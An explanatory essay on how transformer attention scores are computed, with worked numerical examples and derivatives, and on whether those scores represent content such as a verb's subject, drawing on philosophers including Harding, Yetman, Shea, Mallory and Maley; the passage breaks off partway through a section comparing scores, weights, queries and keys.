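# Do attention scores in transformers carry content?

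## How attention scores are computed and what they do

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences such as text, and most of today's large language models are transformers. It compares the words of a text in pairs and computes a number for each pair, called the attention score, which helps determine how much information passes from one word to the other. In "The tiger punched the panther", some part of the network might produce a high score between "punched" and "tiger". This score might represent something, for instance that the tiger did the punching, or it might just be a number that is high at that point in the calculation. If it does represent something, that may or may not affect what the network does next.

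Researchers have disagreed about what attention scores show. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* and remarked that many of its attention units seemed to behave in ways related to the grammar and meaning of sentences. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) later reported in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that researchers had generally come to regard raw attention values as unfaithful explanations of what a model does. Judging between these views requires knowing how the scores are computed.

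Attention began as a form of word alignment in machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector (a list of numbers). In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead had the network compute a weight for every source word before producing each new word. They interpreted each weight as the probability that the new word translates that source word. The alignment was soft, so the network could use both English words to choose the French article when translating "the man" as "l'homme". Vaswani and colleagues removed the surrounding recurrent network, which had read sentences one word at a time, and also applied attention within a single sentence.

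### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer compares tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The split can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is typically one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. The subject of a verb may therefore span several tokens, and an experimenter who wants the score between verb and subject has to choose among them.

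The network first turns each token into a vector, of 512 numbers in the original transformer and of tens of thousands in some large models. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and each part reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in. Elhage and colleagues call the running vector that a token carries through the network its residual stream. Since every part only adds to it, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers contributed. (Most current models also rescale the vector before each part reads it, a step which the formulas below leave out.)

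The feedforward part handles each token separately, so information about "tiger" can reach the vector for "punched" only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The comparison of two vectors does not itself depend on the tokens' positions, so the model needs another source of information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added sine and cosine values that encode position to each token's vector. A score can therefore be high because of the two words' meanings, their positions, or both. Elhage and colleagues found heads in small models that respond mainly to position, including one that attends to the present token or the one before it.

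### From query and key to output

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel (eight in the original transformer). Each head has its own parameters, which are numbers learned in training and fixed afterwards. A head multiplies each token's vector x by three parameter matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To pass information to token i, the head compares the query of i with the key of every token j available to i. The value of j is the information that j passes on.

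The score is the scaled dot product of query and key:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of components in the query and in the key. The dot product multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results, so it is large when both have large components of the same sign in the same places. The softmax function then turns the scores for token i into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

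a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

A fourth parameter matrix, W_O, converts o_i back to the length of the residual stream. The layer then adds the converted outputs of all its heads to token i's vector. Researchers say that token i "attends to" token j when a_ij is high.

The literature uses the terms "score" and "weight" loosely. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "attention scores" for the numbers after the softmax. A score before the softmax depends only on the vectors of the two tokens concerned, whereas a weight after it depends on every score in the same row, that is, on all the tokens that token i can attend to. The softmax preserves only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. If one score exceeds another by 1, its weight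 is e (about 2.7) times as large.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores in a range where the softmax still responds to them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that queries and keys with many components would otherwise give very large dot products. Their explanation treats every component of q and k as a separate random number, unrelated to the others, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each product of two components then also has mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is a sum of d_k such products, so its variance is d_k and its standard deviation is √d_k. Dividing by √d_k brings the standard deviation back to 1 for any d_k.

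In the original transformer, d_k was 64, which gives unscaled dot products a standard deviation of 8. Two tokens whose dot products differ by 8 would receive weights in a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1. After dividing by 8, their scores differ by 1 and the ratio is 2.7 to 1. The independence assumption fits an untrained network better than a trained one, because training aligns certain queries with certain keys. Trained heads do produce very uneven weights despite the scaling.

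### A worked example

In this example, which leaves out the articles, "punched" is the token that receives information, and a head compares it with "tiger", "punched" and "panther". The numbers are invented, and d_k is 4, much smaller than in a real model, so the head divides each dot product by √d_k = 2. The query of "punched" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token j | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
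|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| punched | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| panther | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.107, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) = (0.665, 0.245). In this toy case, the first component of the output comes only from "tiger" and the second only from "panther", so "punched" receives mostly tiger information. Without the division by 2, the scores would be 4, 0 and 2, and the weight on "tiger" would be 0.867.

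If the score for "tiger" is changed to 0 and the other scores stay the same, the exponentials become 1, 1 and 2.718, the weights become about 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576, and the output becomes (0.212, 0.576). "Panther" now has the largest weight instead of "tiger". Its score is still 1, but its weight has more than doubled because the weights must sum to 1 and "tiger" now has less. "Tiger" still contributes to the output, because each weight depends on how its score compares with the others, and a score of 0 is not a special case.

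### Masks and later designs

A token is excluded completely only if its score is minus infinity, since exp(−∞) is 0. Transformers that generate text exclude later tokens this way, using what researchers call a causal mask. During training the whole text is present, and a network learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set all scores from a token to later ones to −∞. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) expresses the same rule as a set of accessible positions. Token i can attend only to positions 1 to i, and the softmax sums over only these.

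With a causal mask, "punched" can no longer attend to "panther". The weights on "tiger" and "punched" become 0.881 and 0.119, and the output becomes (0.881, 0). The verb and its object can then be compared directly only when "panther" is the receiving token, using the query of "panther" and the key of "punched". Encoder models such as BERT, the focus of much of the earlier interpretability research, have no causal mask. They compute a score in each direction for the pair, and the two scores generally differ because a token's query and key come from different parameters.

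Most current models have kept this basic design. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026), Raschka notes that recent open models still closely resemble GPT-2, from 2019, in structure. Two of the changes he lists affect the score or the queries and keys it is computed from. Rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, instead of adding a position pattern to the token's vector. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values.

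Some models go further and replace most of their attention layers with DeltaNet layers, which maintain a running summary of the text. A DeltaNet layer has no softmax over pairs of tokens, so it contains no attention scores in the sense used here. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists two such models, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which have three DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Qwen3.8-27B uses the same ratio, with 48 DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. MiniMax-M2, however, went back from linear to full attention. Conclusions about attention scores cover only part of the computation in models that mix the two layer types.

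### The division of labour in a head

Of a head's four parameter matrices, only W_Q and W_K affect the score, which is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_k. Once the weight a_ij is given, token j adds a_ij W_O W_V x_j to the residual stream of token i, which depends only on the other two matrices, W_V and W_O. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit, which determines where information comes from, and the second the output-value circuit, which determines what the head passes on.

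"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating attention scores separately from the content that attention moves. Suppose we run a model once, record all its attention weights, and then run it again with those weights held fixed. If the transformer has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, which means they are a sum of separate contributions from each source token.

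The split has observable consequences in small trained models. Suppose that a head in a one-layer model makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. Both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep" and receive the same information from it, which raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

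Because of this split, a head's score pattern alone doesn't show what the head is for. A head in which verbs attend to their subjects might pass on the subject's identity, or only whether it is singular or plural. Elhage and colleagues report heads of the second kind, which copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. This helps the model conjugate verbs and choose pronouns.

The separation is less clean in networks with more than one layer. An early head adds its output to the residual stream, and later heads compute their queries, keys and values from that stream, so an early head can change a later head's scores. The best-known example is what Elhage and colleagues call an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It can do this because a head in the layer below has already copied information about the preceding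 token into each token's vector. The score between two tokens then also depends on a third token, the earlier occurrence, which does not appear in the formula.

### How much depends on a single score

The worked example changed one score by a large amount. Calculus gives the effect of a small change in general, and the derivation is short. Applying the quotient rule to the softmax, as *FlashBoB* (2026) does step by step, one finds how the weight on token m responds to the score for token j:

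∂a_im/∂s_ij = a_im (δ_mj − a_ij)

where δ_mj is 1 if m and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's score thus increases its own weight at the rate a_ij(1 − a_ij) and reduces every other weight at the rate a_im a_ij. The output is the sum of values times weights, so one multiplies each of these rates by the value v_m and adds them up:

∂o_i/∂s_ij = Σ_m a_im (δ_mj − a_ij) v_m = a_ij v_j − a_ij Σ_m a_im v_m = a_ij (v_j − o_i)

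The last step uses the fact that Σ_m a_im v_m is the output. Raising the score for token j moves the output towards the value of j, in proportion to the weight j already has. The table gives the result for the unmasked head above, along with the output after the token is removed completely.

| Token j | Weight | Change in output per unit of score | Output without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 0.665 | (0.223, −0.163) | (0, 0.731) |
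| punched | 0.090 | (−0.060, −0.022) | (0.731, 0.269) |
| panther | 0.245 | (−0.163, 0.185) | (0.881, 0) |

A token's score has little effect when its weight is near zero, because even a sizeable change in the score leaves the weight near zero. The score also has little effect when the token's value vector is close to the current mixture, so that v_j − o_i is small. For example, suppose "tiger" had the value (0, 0.731) instead of (1, 0). This is exactly the mixture that "punched" and "panther" would produce between them, so the output would be (0, 0.731) whatever score "tiger" got, even though its weight is 0.665. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves that when all the values are equal, training can no longer adjust the queries and keys, because no change of score affects the loss. Shahbazi, Thrash and Kolouri (2026) state in *OVAL* that, in general, a change of scores alters the output only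 when it moves attention between tokens with different values.

Changing a token's score also has little effect when its weight is near 1, because the output already nearly equals that token's value. *Echo* (2026) states the matching result for queries, that very concentrated attention suppresses the effect of small changes in the query. These results hold only for small changes. Raising the score for "tiger" from 2 to 4 lifts the first component of the output from 0.665 to 0.936, whereas extrapolating from the derivative would give an impossible 1.11.

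The removal figures in the table's last column follow a similar formula. *PeekKV* (2026) proves that removing token j changes the output by exactly a_ij/(1 − a_ij) × (o_i − v_j). The value of "punched" is (0, 0), so it adds nothing to the sum, but removing it changes the output from (0.665, 0.245) to (0.731, 0.269) because the other two tokens then share the 9 per cent of the weight it had taken. Heads in trained models often place attention on tokens that, like this one, add little or nothing to the sum.

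Goel and colleagues had derived the size of this change a year earlier, while trying to reduce the memory that models use. A model that writes a long text has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and several methods discard the tokens with the lowest attention weights. Goel and colleagues objected that these methods ignore the values, and instead ranked tokens by how much removing them would change the output. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, this correction improved three existing methods overall, with a reported gain of more than 30 per cent for one of them, H2O. These results suggest that attention weights are only a rough guide to a token's effect on the output.

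The effect of a score is also distinct from the effect of a token. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) splits a token vector's influence on a head's output into a value path and a weight path. Through the value path, changing the vector for "tiger" changes the value it passes on, with the weights held fixed. Through the weight path, the same change alters the key for "tiger" and therefore the weights. Replacing one word with another affects both paths, so only changing the score directly isolates the weight path.

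The derivative matters during training as well. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, work out how the loss, the measure of a network's error, depends on each score. In the notation used here their result is

∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij u_i · (v_j − o_i)

where u_i is the direction in which a change of the head's output would increase the loss fastest. Training moves scores against this gradient. It raises the score for a token whose value would reduce the error by more than the current mixture does, and lowers the score for a token whose value would do worse. They derive this for a single head that feeds the prediction directly, and in a deep network u_i would itself depend on all the later layers. Still, the scores of a trained head are partly the product of what earlier scores did to the output.

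So scores are causally active in at least the weakest sense, because changing a score changes the head's output if the score's token has some weight and a distinctive value. Later layers may not use that output, or may even cancel it. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some heads and neurons are cancelling earlier output when they write the negative of what they read. This causal effect also doesn't explain why a score is high, since the derivative has the same form in a head that tracks the subjects of verbs, a head that always attends to the preceding token, and an untrained head with random parameters.

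## What it takes for a score to carry content

A number can affect a model's output without having content. For example, the dimension of a head's query vectors, d_k, affects every score the head computes, but nobody takes it to represent anything in the input sentence. Philosophers of cognitive science have long tried to say what else a representation needs, mostly with brains in mind, and several have recently applied their conditions to language models.

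### Vehicle and content

A street map of Toronto is made of paper and ink, and it represents the layout of the city's streets. Philosophers call the paper and ink the vehicle and the street layout the content. Only the content can be false, for instance if the map shows a street running north that in fact runs east. The same content can have a different vehicle, such as the pixels of a phone screen.

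Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies the distinction to neural networks and stresses that only the vehicle interacts with the rest of the system. Later layers receive numbers, and they multiply and add those numbers by the same rules whatever the numbers stand for. In "The tiger punched the panther", the candidate vehicle is a number, say a score of 2 between "punched" and "tiger", and the candidate content is that "tiger" is the subject of "punched". (The weight after the softmax or the weighted value might be the vehicle instead, and the same conditions would apply to it.)

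Interpretability researchers often blur the distinction by using "feature" for both sides of it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an online essay written for them, collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a curve detector inside an image network and sometimes means the curve in the picture. Below, "feature" always refers to content, such as being a verb's subject.

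The fact that "tiger" is the subject of "punched" is about words. It is less clear how a model trained only on text could represent a fact about the world, such as one animal hitting another. Williams (2025) takes up this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Harding avoids it by fixing a task and considering which properties of the input a model represents in performing it. Her approach is enough for grammatical roles.

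### Why information is too cheap

One might think that a score represents whatever it carries information about. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how surprising its values are on average, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains given the value of Y. Smoke carries information about fire because seeing smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire.

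Suppose a head scores 100 verb-noun pairs, and the noun is the verb's subject in 50 of them. The head gives a high score to 40 of the 50 subjects and 10 of the 50 other nouns. Without the score, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a noun is the subject. Knowing whether the score is high lets us guess correctly 80 per cent of the time and reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so the score carries about 0.28 bits of information about whether the noun is the subject.

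A head could reach these figures without sensitivity to grammar. English subjects usually come before their verbs and objects after them, so a head that gave earlier nouns higher scores would tend to score subjects higher too. Even a head with random parameters produces scores that carry some information about the words, because each score is a function of the two tokens' vectors. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Yetman notes. In the example, subjecthood carries 0.28 bits of information about the score, yet the fact that a noun is a subject does not represent a score.

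The network may also never use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes this point about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers. An accurate probe shows that the numbers contain the information, but that information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may not use it.

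Requiring a score to have a causal effect as well as carry information adds little if any effect counts. In machine learning, people commonly call every internal state of a network a "representation". Yetman cites the philosopher William Ramsey, who complained in 2017 that this turns the representational theory of mind into a "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". By that standard, nearly all attention scores would be representations, leaving nothing to investigate.

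### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman wants conditions strict enough to preserve the explanatory work that representations do in cognitive science. On his account an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if four things hold:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can exploit that information.
- Behaviour: by exploiting it, S is able to behave robustly in matters to do with z.
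- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour.

He holds that the four conditions together are sufficient but takes no position on whether each is necessary, so a score that fails one of them might still represent something.

Strictly, the information condition requires only that mutual information be greater than zero. Yetman expects it to be much higher in practice, because a system with limited resources gains little from a nearly useless stand-in. The map of Toronto can meet the condition even if it is incomplete or partly inaccurate.

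Exploitability is harder to pin down, because information is not a substance and has no causal powers of its own. Yetman takes S to exploit the information if S's behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits the content. A person who can find her way by a map can exploit the information it carries about the streets. If she could only use it to soak up spilt milk, the map would still have an effect, but one unrelated to the streets. An experimenter can test for exploitability by changing R and checking whether the behaviour changes as it should if R has the supposed content. Suppose she lowered the score for "tiger" and raised the score for "panther". If the "tiger" score represented the subject, the model should now continue as though the panther had done the punching. If it produced gibberish, that would show only that the score had some effect on the output.

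The word "enables" in Yetman's behaviour condition is deliberately weak. The map enables its owner to get around Toronto, but so do her glasses, and the map would be no use without some procedure for reading it. "Robust" is a stricter requirement, because robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. A description of the squirrel's nerves and muscles would be different each time, whereas a representation of the feeder's location helps explain all the cases together.

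Memorised responses don't generalise in this way, and Yetman argues from this that some language models represent things. One of his examples is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. After training on ordinary data, it made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on games from the full tree. Yetman also discusses a study in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names and tested it on unseen colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they reassigned the names so that every pair changed but the relations between the colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 per cent. It was 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs randomly,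 so the model seems to have relied on those relations. Neither result shows which part of the network represents the game or the colours, so neither is evidence about attention scores in particular.

The role condition ties the behaviour to a particular state. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but its owner does nothing that depends on the ink supply, so the map plays no part in any such behaviour and doesn't represent the supply. Similarly, a score might carry information about both a noun's grammatical role and how common the noun is, but it would represent only the feature that the model uses the score to respond to.

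### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

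Under her treatment of information, a single activation vector carries no information on its own, because a quantity that never varies has no mutual information with anything. The vector carries information only as one of the many that the network produces for different inputs, and only relative to some way of decoding them. Likewise, a score of 2 for "tiger" is informative only when compared with the scores that the head gives in other cases. A claim about the content of one score is therefore partly a claim about how the head behaves in general.

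Under Harding's counterfactual test for use, the system uses the information if removing it, while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, would make the output worse. She sees two difficulties. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so experimenters have to use probes as stand-ins for them. The same activations can also carry information about several properties, so removing information about one may damage information about another.

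On her account, a representation is incorrect if the later part of the system handles it as usual and so treats the input as having a property it lacks. She supposes that BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains this by saying BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation requires something inside BERT that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

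Another of her example sentences can be adapted to attention. In "The man with the children … at us", BERT has to fill the gap and should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose a head normally gives its highest score from a verb position to the subject, and later layers use what the head passes on to choose between singular and plural. Suppose also that in this sentence the highest score goes to "children" and BERT chooses "wave". We could call this an error about the subject, or we could say that the head represents the nearest preceding noun, which would make the score correct. Harding's definition favours calling it an error, because the later layers used the score to make the verb agree, and a verb agrees with its subject. Without some such standard, any score could count as correct simply because the head gave it, and saying that scores carry content would add nothing to a description of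 what makes the head attend where it does.

Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and Yetman replies that neither explains anything by itself. A traveller who holds a perfect map the wrong way round will get lost. A driver whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do very well if she stays on the highways. These cases show that we cannot infer how accurate a representation is from how well the behaviour succeeds. They give weaker support for dropping the possibility of error as a condition, since the driver's map is mostly wrong. Yetman can accept that representations are often wrong and still deny that the possibility of error should be a condition.

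Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether one task is enough to show representation. Harding's criteria establish that a system represents a property in performing a given task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. The same distinction applies to an attention head, whose scores may help with subjects in only one kind of test sentence or wherever the subject matters.

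### Relations between vehicles

Yetman's and Harding's conditions apply to internal states of any kind. An attention score is unusual in that the head computes it from two token vectors, and its supposed content is also a relation between two things, a verb and its subject. Similarly, the distance between two points on a map represents the distance between two places.

Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, separates this from two simpler arrangements. Paul Revere's signal was one lantern if the British were coming by land and two if by sea. This system is nominal, because it makes no difference that two is more than one. The honeybee's dance is organised, because more waggles mean that the nectar is farther away, and so similar dances stand for similar distances. But no bee compares two dances, and the relation between one dance and another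 represents nothing. Shea reserves the term "structural representation" for complex representations like the map, in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things those vehicles represent.

His example from the brain is place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a particular location. When the animal plans a route, these cells fire in chains that correspond to possible paths, and it can choose the shortest path by choosing the shortest chain. If one cell activates another, that relation represents that the two locations are near each other. He contrasts this with a circuit in which a third neuron adds up the firing rates of two others. One of the two may fire faster, but nothing in the circuit responds to that difference as such, so the difference doesn't represent anything.

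The same contrast applies to token vectors. The vectors for "tiger" and "panther" may be similar because the words have similar meanings, which makes them organised in Shea's sense. But their similarity represents something in its own right only if some operation in the network responds to it.

Fintan Mallory argues that attention heads contain such an operation. This account of his view relies on *Representation in LLMs*, his own summary of the paper "Formats of representation in large language models". He thinks that if networks represent anything at all, it is a mistake to look for one kind of vehicle or one format. A representation's format is roughly how it is built. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo (2023) define it by the computational transformations that a vehicle can undergo. Natural languages combine words that refer to objects with sentences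 that can be true, and Mallory expects similar variety inside a network.

Mallory finds content in at least two places in a transformer. Directions in the embedding space, the space of token vectors, represent features. Relations between embeddings also carry content, and a head computes them in QKᵀ, the table of dot products between every query and every key. He also classifies representations by format. Some tokenisation schemes are nominal because nothing about a token's number reflects what the token means. Other representations are analogue because the structure of their vehicles mirrors some structure in the world, and these are structural if the model also computes with the relations between the vehicles.

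On this view, a relation between vehicles can represent something only if some operation uses it. The distance between two embeddings, like the relation between two bee dances, exists whether or not anything uses it. The dot product makes the relation between embeddings available to the rest of the computation. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single hidden vector and have no operation that computes relations between embeddings. He concludes that attention makes networks more expressive because it gives them access to content that would otherwise be implicit.

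His contrast holds for plain recurrent networks, but the translation network of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio was recurrent and also used attention to compare pairs of vectors. The argument also leaves open whether a plain recurrent network can represent who punched whom. It might do so with a direction in its hidden vector, which would not be a structural representation.

An attention score can depend on direction, unlike a distance, which is how Mallory describes the relation between embeddings. The distance between "punched" and "tiger" is the same both ways, but the two scores can differ. Suppose the vector for "tiger" is (1, 0), the vector for "punched" is (0, 1), and W_QᵀW_K has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Before scaling, the score is then 1 when "punched" receives information from "tiger" and 0 in the other direction. This asymmetry suits the content in question because the subject relation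 also has a direction.

The more serious difficulty is that every head computes dot products, including heads with random parameters. If the dot product alone counted as exploiting the relation, every head would have structural representations. The dot product therefore makes structural representation possible, but whether a particular head has it depends on the score's downstream effects.

### Mallory's dispute with Maley

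In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Corey Maley argues that structural and analogue representation are the same thing. He starts from the liquid thermometer, which is analogue because its column gets taller as the temperature rises. A photograph extends the same principle to more dimensions. A point further left in the photograph stands for a point further left in the scene, and the grey level at each point varies with the light there. Maps and three-dimensional models work the same way, so in his view they differ from thermometers only in having more dimensions.

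The dispute turns partly on how exactly the vehicles must match what they represent. Let X and Y be two sets, with a relation R on X and a relation R′ on Y. In Mallory's terms, a function f from X to Y is a homomorphism if

R(x₁, x₂) if and only if R′(f(x₁), f(x₂))

for all x₁ and x₂ in X. A partial isomorphism meets the same condition but must also pair elements one to one, though it may leave some elements of either set unpaired. Mallory's paper had defined both analogue and structural representation by partial isomorphism.

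Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, his full paper, argues that one-to-one matching is too strict. Imagine a thermometer whose column moves in steps of 1 cm between 0 and 100, with 1 cm for each degree. It has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so many temperatures must share a height. A homomorphism allows this and thereby makes room for the idea of resolution. (Maley maps temperatures to heights and requires only that order never be reversed, which is weaker than Mallory's "if and only if".)

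Mallory concedes the point for a different reason. A one-to-one pairing would rule out redundancy, in which two vehicles have the same content, and he now finds it odd that he ever required it. Transformers need the looser definition. If "Ralph punched the panther" begins with the tokens "R" and "alph", both stand for the same subject, and a one-to-one pairing of tokens with words would leave out one of the tokens.

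Mallory does not accept that analogue and structural representation are the same. An analogue system can be useful even if nothing compares its states. For instance, noise that changes the vehicle slightly will change the content only slightly. For structural representation, Mallory also requires computations that act on the relations themselves. A medium can gain dimensions of variation without gaining any operation that responds to them, so its richness doesn't show that it represents structurally. Shea similarly remarks that whether two neurons fire at the same moment is causally irrelevant unless some later process can detect it.

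Maley excludes trivial matches by requiring the mapping to preserve a natural ordering, such as the order of magnitudes from less to greater. He points out that otherwise one could map 0 °C to 12 cm, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm, then invent an ordering of heights that makes the mapping preserve structure. Scores do have a natural ordering. But being a subject is not a matter of degree, so on his account a score would more plausibly stand for something graded, such as how likely a word is to be the subject or how closely two words are related in topic.

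The dispute is of limited help in deciding whether attention scores carry content. Maley sets aside what makes something a representation and considers only what kind of representation it is. Mallory also requires an operation, but every attention head meets that requirement. In *Intro to the Symposium*, their introduction to the collection containing both papers, Sprevak and Fallon warn of the difficulties that arise when people apply assumptions about maps and diagrams to what is inside brains and AI systems. A map's reader already knows what maps are for, but only later steps of the computation use a score, so any content it has must come from how the network produces and uses it.

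### A single attention property for each head

Giunti and Garavaglia's October 2026 preprint, *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, takes a more formal approach and assigns a meaning to every score at once. It treats each component of a vector as the value of some property. The components of a head's queries correspond to one list of properties, and the components of its keys correspond to another. When the head compares a query with a key, each key property replaces the corresponding query property, and the results combine into a single property, called A.

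All the keys in a head share the same list of properties, so A is the same for every token and only its value varies. In the worked example with "punched" as the receiving token, the scores for "tiger", "punched" and "panther" were 2, 0 and 1. On this reading, these are three values of one attention property, one for each token. This interpretation already applies to the dot products before division by √d_k, which Giunti and Garavaglia call raw scores, and scaling, masking and the softmax don't change it.

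This makes precise the idea that all the scores in a head measure the same thing, A, but it doesn't identify A. A could be closeness to being the verb's subject, nearness in the sentence, or some mixture that has no name in English. Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge that their framework doesn't explain what makes a state represent or why it has one content and not another. Their interpretation also doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so it seems to fit a head with random parameters as well as a trained one. A claim about the content of a particular head's scores would still need evidence about that head.

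### Four questions about a score

The philosophical accounts overlap enough to yield four questions about any score and any feature that it might represent.

1. Does the score track the feature? If the feature is being the verb's subject, the score should be higher for subjects than for other nouns in many different sentences. These need to include sentences in which the subject follows the verb and sentences in which another noun stands closer to it, since otherwise the score might be tracking position.

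2. Does a later step use the score accordingly? The softmax uses every score, so it is not enough that some later step does. A change in the score should change what the model does about the subject in particular, in the direction that the supposed content predicts. A score could be a necessary link in the causal chain and fail this test.

3. Does that use explain robust behaviour? The model might, for instance, make verbs agree with their subjects in unfamiliar sentences and across long distances. The score has to contribute to that ability. If the model did equally well without it, the explanation would have to lie elsewhere.

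4. Can the score be wrong? There should be possible cases in which the head gives a high score to a word that is not the subject and the later layers treat that word as the subject anyway. Yetman would not insist on this condition, but such cases help to separate a score that represents the subject from one that represents the nearest noun. When the two differ, as in "The man with the children waves at us", a high score for "children" is a mistake only if the score represents the subject.

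## Choosing which number is the vehicle

In the worked example, the head produced a score of 2, a weight of 0.665 and a weighted value of (0.665, 0) for the pair "punched" and "tiger". Each of these is a candidate for the vehicle, and so is the relation between the two tokens' vectors that the score measures. The choice among the four may affect whether the vehicle tracks the subject and whether later steps use it.

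One way to compare the candidate numbers is to look for changes in them that leave the head's output the same. Later steps cannot respond to such a change, so any content those steps use must lie in some other aspect of the number.

### Scores and weights

Suppose we add a constant c to every score in the row for "punched". Each exponential grows by the factor e^c, their sum grows by the same factor, and the two cancel:

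exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = e^c exp(s_ij) / (e^c Σ_m exp(s_im)) = a_ij

Adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores have an effect. The scores 2, 0 and 1 give the same weights as 7, 5 and 6, namely 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. The constant can also vary from one receiving token to the next, so a score of 2 in the row for "punched" can't be compared with a score of 2 in another row or another sentence.

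Trained models contain constants that shift every score in a row equally. A BERT head adds a learned bias vector b_K to every key, which adds (q_i · b_K) / √d_k to every score in row i. Deleting the bias would change scores throughout the model but leave every attention weight the same.

One reason to choose the score is that it depends on the vectors of only two tokens, just as the claim that "tiger" is the subject of "punched" concerns only two words. A weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose the sentence had a second subject, "lion", which also scored 2, and the other scores stayed the same. The weight on "tiger" would fall from 0.665 to 0.399, although "tiger" would be no less a subject than before. The scores for "tiger" and "panther" would still differ by 1.

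In favour of the weight, scores affect the output only through the weights. If an experimenter holds a row of weights fixed, changing the scores behind them does nothing. But the two candidates are closer than they look, because

s_ij − s_im = ln(a_ij / a_im)

You can compute the score differences in a row from all its weights, and vice versa. A claim about which noun is the subject fits a score difference, or equivalently a ratio of weights, better than any single score or weight.

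### Queries, keys and the relation between embeddings

The queries and keys behind a score are much less fixed than the score. Take any invertible matrix M, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by M^{−T} W_K, where M^{−T} is the transposed inverse of M. The scores do not change:

(M q_i) · (M^{−T} k_j) = q_iᵀ Mᵀ M^{−T} k_j = q_i · k_j

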